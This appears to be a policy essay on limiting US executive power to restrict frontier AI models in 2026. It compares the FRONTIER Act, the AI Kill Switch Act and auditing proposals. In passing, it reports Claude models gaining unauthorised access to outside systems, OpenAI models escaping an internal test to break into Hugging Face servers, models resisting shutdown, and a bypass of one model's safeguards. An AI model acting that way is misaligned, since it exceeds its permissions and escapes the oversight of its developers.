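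So far, it is only a prediction that unpredictable enforcement will lead developers to hide flaws, and the visible evidence is against it. In the June settlement, Anthropic promised to tell officials about significant jailbreaks. It later reported four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and both Anthropic and OpenAI told the government about weaknesses they had found in encryption. Fear could explain some of this openness, since a company that officials already distrust has more to lose if they discover a flaw it hid. California and the European Union also require developers to report serious incidents. But the visible evidence is bound to look reassuring, because it leaves out any flaws that companies have kept to themselves.

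Unpredictable enforcement also gives companies a reason to report each other's flaws. Amazon was a large investor in Anthropic, but a direct competitor might call an official to hurt a rival's business. That could expose more real dangers, but it could also produce more trivial or misleading reports.

### When fear makes developers more careful

Fear of intervention can also improve safety. Reinsch thought the June order would most likely lead to more testing and stronger defences against misuse in hacking. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the method Amazon had found. This is the best-documented example of extra care, although the company would probably have fixed the flaw without an order, perhaps more slowly. Reinsch also warned that no technical fix is permanent.

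The invented example omits this benefit because it includes only the company's profits. Under a secret rule, officials see every model, including some dangerous ones that a published rule would have missed. Each extra consultation costs 10. If a dangerous model would do 1,000 worth of harm to the public, the benefit covers the cost as long as at least one in every hundred extra consultations stops such a model. That may be a worthwhile trade for a technology whose dangers nobody can list in advance.

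Legal scholars have studied the same trade-off in other fields. Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that a vague standard can make people either too careful or not careful enough. People have a reason to take extra care if it lowers their chance of punishment. But they have less reason to be careful if careless people often escape punishment and careful people are sometimes punished anyway.

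Which of these applies to frontier developers depends on whether officials reward caution. In the discouraging case of Fable 5, government testers praised even the original safeguards, according to Anthropic, but the model still went offline. A developer could reasonably conclude that it should spend its money on relations with Washington instead of on better safeguards. Secrecy about which abilities worry officials also makes it hard for developers to know where to be cautious. They will probably concentrate on whatever last got a rival into trouble, which in 2026 was hacking, and may pay less attention to dangers that have not yet made the news.

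## Proposals to limit executive discretion, and the case for keeping it

John Locke distrusted arbitrary decrees, but he also thought that a ruler sometimes has to act where the law gives no answer. He defined prerogative as the power to act at discretion for the public good, "without the prescription of the law, and sometimes even against it". The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule make a modern version of this argument in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They want judges and legislators to defer to the executive in an emergency because it can act faster, knows more and can keep secrets.

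Rules about frontier AI go out of date quickly, which gives this argument some support. Dean Ball, the former White House official, wants clear rules instead of official discretion. But in *What Should Be Done*, a late June 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional, he concedes that a safety standard issued the next day might be irrelevant by September. The most detailed bill before Congress would give officials 180 days to write its first rules. OpenAI took less time than that to preview a model comparable to Anthropic's Mythos.

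Officials may also have evidence they cannot share. If an intercepted message makes them suspect one of a developer's partners, explaining the suspicion could reveal the interception.

Failing to stop a dangerous model is also harder to undo than stopping a safe one, since a government can lift an order but cannot recall published weights. In the earlier invented example, the developer lost 60 from an order and the public lost 1,000 from a dangerous model. An official who weighed only those two losses should stop a model whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds about 6% (60 ÷ 1,060). About 94% of orders issued at that threshold would turn out to be unnecessary, so an unnecessary order is weak evidence of bad faith.

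The same reasoning limits how long an official should be able to act on suspicion. The loss from a mistaken order grows each day it stays in force, and officials should be using that time to find out whether the danger is real. A 6% chance that it is real may be enough to justify issuing an order, but it is a bad reason to keep the order in force a month later.

Posner and Vermeule also assume that the executive is well informed, which Ball doubts in the case of AI. He wrote that nobody he knew in the administration had frontier AI experience. He also wrote that senior officials had hired someone who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic to head the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then fired him within days. Ball had an interest in the dispute, since officials were restricting his future employer, OpenAI. But Saif Khan, the former Commerce Department adviser, made much the same complaint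 about expertise.

The lack of a statute also limits officials. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* argues that without one, the government can regulate AI companies only through "ad hoc legal contortions" with export controls and supply-chain designations. Courts may reject these measures even if the danger is real.

### Published standards and licensed auditors

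Ball thought officials were holding back models because they did not know what would make one safe enough. He predicted that they would refuse every developer until they had a standard. That was too pessimistic, since Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 both reached the public within about two weeks. But there was still no published test that the next developer could use.

Ball's programme starts from the safety frameworks that state law already requires developers to publish. He would make that requirement national. Private auditors, licensed by the government, would check whether each company follows its framework and how it controls the use of its own AI to build better AI. The government could then require the largest developers to hold a certificate, or encourage them to get one by offering government contracts or protection from some lawsuits. Ball prefers private auditors because they can pay more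 than the civil service, buy computing power quickly and perhaps win the trust of foreign regulators.

The auditors would examine the company instead of approving each model. Ball (2025) had already argued for regulating developers in a paper he co-wrote before joining the White House. In his June essay, he adds that a model's weights may soon change every day and differ between users, so a regulator might have no fixed product to approve.

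Such audits would have to examine much more than what a company publishes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines them as rigorous outside checks based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". It sets out four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checks designed to work even against deception.

Ball admits that the auditors would at first check companies only against their own promises. This would give developers a reason to promise little, as California's law does. His programme also leaves the government's export powers in place, so a developer that passed its audit could still receive a letter like Howard Lutnick's.

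OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed outside evaluation in June but disagreed about what should happen when a model fails. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that under OpenAI's proposal, the evaluators could not block a release. Anthropic proposed testing modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed.

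Anthropic's plan would also require a risk report at least every six months and an evaluator with no financial ties to the developer, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In the accompanying essay, Amodei wrote that the milder measures Anthropic had previously supported, such as transparency laws, were not enough. But Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also warned against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power". Days later, Lutnick ordered restrictions on two of Anthropic's models.

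Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He called for legislation requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. He also called for the government to have the power to block risky training, and suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

Power over training would need especially careful limits, because officials would have to predict what a model will be able to do instead of testing the finished model, as they can before a release. A developer would find it harder to prove them wrong. The proposed wait would be easier to plan for, provided the law defined "much stronger".

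### Emergency powers with limits

The Center for American Progress accepts that the executive may need to stop a model, and that the June order may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create an explicit, temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. These protections would apply whatever legal authority a President used, which matters because officials used procurement law against Anthropic in March and export law in June.

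A congressional override would constrain the President less than it sounds. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot cancel an executive action unless both houses pass a measure and present it to the President. The President can veto that measure, and Congress then needs two-thirds of each house to enact it. Trump vetoed such a measure in 2019, when Congress voted to end the emergency he had declared at the Mexican border. Congress would have more control over a power that expired unless lawmakers voted to extend it.

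The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill measures that risk by the same thresholds for casualties and damage as California's SB 53. The procedure has four steps:

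1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary finding. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must disclose the evidence, justify the order and decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a fresh finding.
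4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal trial court in Washington, which applies the arbitrary-and-capricious test.

Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to withdraw it once those conditions were met. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed auditor. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary.

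The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk. A developer could sue to stop any other restriction imposed on that ground. This clause would do more than anything in Ball's programme to prevent another improvised order, but an official could try to avoid it by giving a different reason. Lutnick cited diversion to foreign military intelligence, and Pete Hegseth cited the risk to the Pentagon's supply chain. A judge would then have to hear another argument about pretext and decide whether catastrophic risk was a "substantial part" of the real reason.

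The FRONTIER Act covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials may raise that threshold but not lower it. Ball points out that developers need less computation every year to build an equally capable model. More and more dangerous models will therefore fall below the threshold, where neither the emergency power nor the limits on officials would apply. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, adds that the bill creates a confidential channel for reporting incidents but drops the whistleblower protections in the sponsors' earlier draft.

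The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) gives a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, but only after an incident such as a model resisting shutdown, escaping its developer's control, or unintentionally causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The Secretary's response must be proportionate. The developer has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the request is considered refused if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. The order has no expiry date.

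Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced this bill after OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). The bill might not cover that case, because it excludes incidents that occur during "structured testing" and the models had escaped from an internal test. The government could argue that a break-in at another company was no longer part of the test, but the sponsors could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

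The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would leave officials less to decide, because Congress would forbid a class of systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A published ban meets the demand for a clear rule only if developers can tell which systems have those traits. In November, *Reason* argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* that the bill would cover systems already in use.

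Londoño, of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that limiting the government's power to punish AI developers is as urgent as limiting the developers themselves, because unclear powers endanger protected speech. To be effective, limits on the government would have to cover contracts as well as releases. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would probably not have stopped Hegseth from designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

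| Order or proposal | Who decides | Standard | Notice and hearing | How long | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Commerce Secretary | General export provisions, with no published test for models | 90 minutes' warning, by Anthropic's account; no hearing | Until Commerce withdrew it | Constitutional claims and claims that Commerce acted far outside the law |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Notice unless there is no time; hearing decision within 30 days of a request | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Trial court in Washington, after a final order |
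| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | A listed incident has occurred | No prior notice; answer within five days of a petition | No limit | D.C. Circuit |
| Center for American Progress | The executive | Requirements that Congress would set | Disclosure; no hearing specified | Temporary, with no period specified | Courts and perhaps Congress |
| Ball's programme | Licensed private auditors | The developer's published framework | None specified | None specified | None specified |

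### The bills' prospects

None of the three bills has become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed that bill still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on the same day in July, has not visibly advanced either. All three will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass them first, though members can reintroduce them. Casar has said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI is a priority for the next Congress.

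Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the new members to want stricter regulation but notes that their bills will have to survive a presidential veto. Zvi reports in *AI #176 Part 2* that Sriram Krishnan, an outgoing White House adviser, said Trump would never support a formal licensing regime. The FRONTIER Act does not require a licence to release a model, which may help its chances. But it would take away powers that Trump's officials have already used, and it would need his signature or a congressional override.

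### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, Trump's adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control. Large companies can gain from strict rules if they can afford to comply and smaller rivals cannot. Sacks had also objected to restrictions in June, when the White House was imposing them. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes his warning that the country would depart from Trump's pro-innovation strategy "at our peril".

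The worry about cost is reasonable. If an audit cost $20 million a year, it would take about 0.03% of Anthropic's annualised revenue of $65 billion in July, but 20% of the revenue of a company that earns $100 million. Ball's programme would also use the leading developers' frameworks as the first standard, so newcomers would have to follow practices designed around their competitors.

The FRONTIER Act deals with much of this by exempting small companies. Only a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need continuing assessment by a licensed auditor. Simpler annual audits would begin at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending. A company that has spent $1 billion on AI can probably afford $20 million for an audit.

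Auditors are easier to capture than the law, because a developer that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. The FRONTIER Act forbids auditors and developers from having financial interests in each other, but lets developers hire their own auditors. Anthropic's June plan goes further, with a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies.

Amodei's proposed wait is a poor example of capture, because it would hurt the leading developer the most by giving its rivals 60 to 90 days to catch up. Anthropic does have an interest in rules that restrain officials, given how officials have treated it, but any developer in its position would have the same interest. Rejecting legislation would not keep the large companies out of rule-making, since three of them commented on the secret August framework.

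### The June order under each safeguard

**Written reasons** might well have changed what Lutnick ordered. He would have had to say whether he was worried about Amazon's method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, the organisations using Mythos 5, or the abilities of both models. If he was worried about the organisations, he could have restricted Mythos 5 and left Fable 5 online. If he was worried about the safeguards, Anthropic would have known what to fix. Written reasons can be false or incomplete, but courts can examine them, as two did with Emil Michael's memorandum.

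In a real emergency, writing a page of reasons might take an hour or two. A longer explanation could follow within days. Officials would have to keep technical details out of the public version so that attackers could not copy the method.

**A hearing within days** might have shortened the order, depending on who held it. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes "agonising rounds of negotiation" in which Anthropic had to demonstrate its new classifier. A hearing before one of Lutnick's own staff would have added little to those talks except a record. An independent examiner could have compared Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 in the first week and perhaps narrowed the order. But Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that there was no independent technical standard, so the examiner would have had to decide how much danger was acceptable.

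The FRONTIER Act's hearing would have come too late. Even if Anthropic had applied on 12 June, the Secretary could have waited until 12 July to decide, 12 days after Lutnick withdrew the order. The comparison with other models also might not have helped Anthropic under the bill. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes publicly available information only if it comes from a source other than a foundation model, the general-purpose kind of model behind a chatbot.

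A hearing before an order could be dangerous, because the model would stay available while the lawyers argued. A hearing afterwards carries less risk, and its main drawback is that it may occupy the engineers trying to fix the flaw.

**Automatic expiry** would probably have changed what Anthropic conceded more than how long its models stayed offline. A 45-day limit would have run until 27 July, long after the order ended. With a 14-day limit, the order would have expired on 26 June, but Lutnick was still negotiating over Fable 5 and would probably have renewed it. A law like the FRONTIER Act would have required him to make a fresh finding of danger first. Anthropic could then have fixed the flaw and refused to promise early access to future models. Lutnick also could not have threatened to reimpose the order merely because the company broke such a promise.

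The length of the limit matters because, as Ball notes, developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months after its release. If that period lasts 120 days, the 18-day shutdown took up 15% of it, and a 45-day order would take up 37.5%. In an emergency, however, a short limit may force officials to stop investigating to prepare a renewal. If they miss the deadline, a dangerous model could return to the market.

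**A judge who can see classified evidence** would mainly have made the order more legitimate. Judge Rita Lin took 17 days to block the measures against Anthropic in March. At the same speed, a lawsuit filed on Monday 15 June would have produced a ruling on 2 July, the day after Fable 5 returned. The ruling would still have clarified for other developers whether using a hosted model is an export. Officials who expected a judge to read their evidence might also have written a narrower order.

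The FRONTIER Act would not have provided even this. It bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except in challenges to the Act's constitutionality or the Secretary's authority under it. Any other challenge to an order that ended after 18 days would never have reached a judge. Congress could fix this by letting a developer continue its case after an order lapses.

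Judicial review does little to slow an emergency response if the order stays in force during the case, as the FRONTIER Act provides unless the judge decides otherwise. Protecting secrets during review is harder. Federal judges already read classified evidence in private in some cases, but the company cannot answer evidence it has not seen. The bill's hearing procedure, by contrast, requires the Secretary to show the developer "all information" behind an order, with no exception for secrets, so officials might leave out their best evidence to protect a source. Lawyers with security clearances could see the material on the company's behalf, but a small developer may have no such lawyers.

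The safeguard most likely to have kept Fable 5 online is a duty to choose the narrowest order that would work. Rasser (2026) argues for intermediate options in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. The FRONTIER Act would allow an order limited to particular users or uses but would not require one. The AI Kill Switch Act calls for officials to consider slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or returning users to an earlier version. In June, Commerce could have told Anthropic to block Fable 5 from helping with hacking until the company fixed the safeguards, and the Canadian lawyer could have kept using it for contracts. But a partial block can fail. Amazon's researchers had just found a way around one, so officials who believed the model itself was dangerous had some reason to distrust another.
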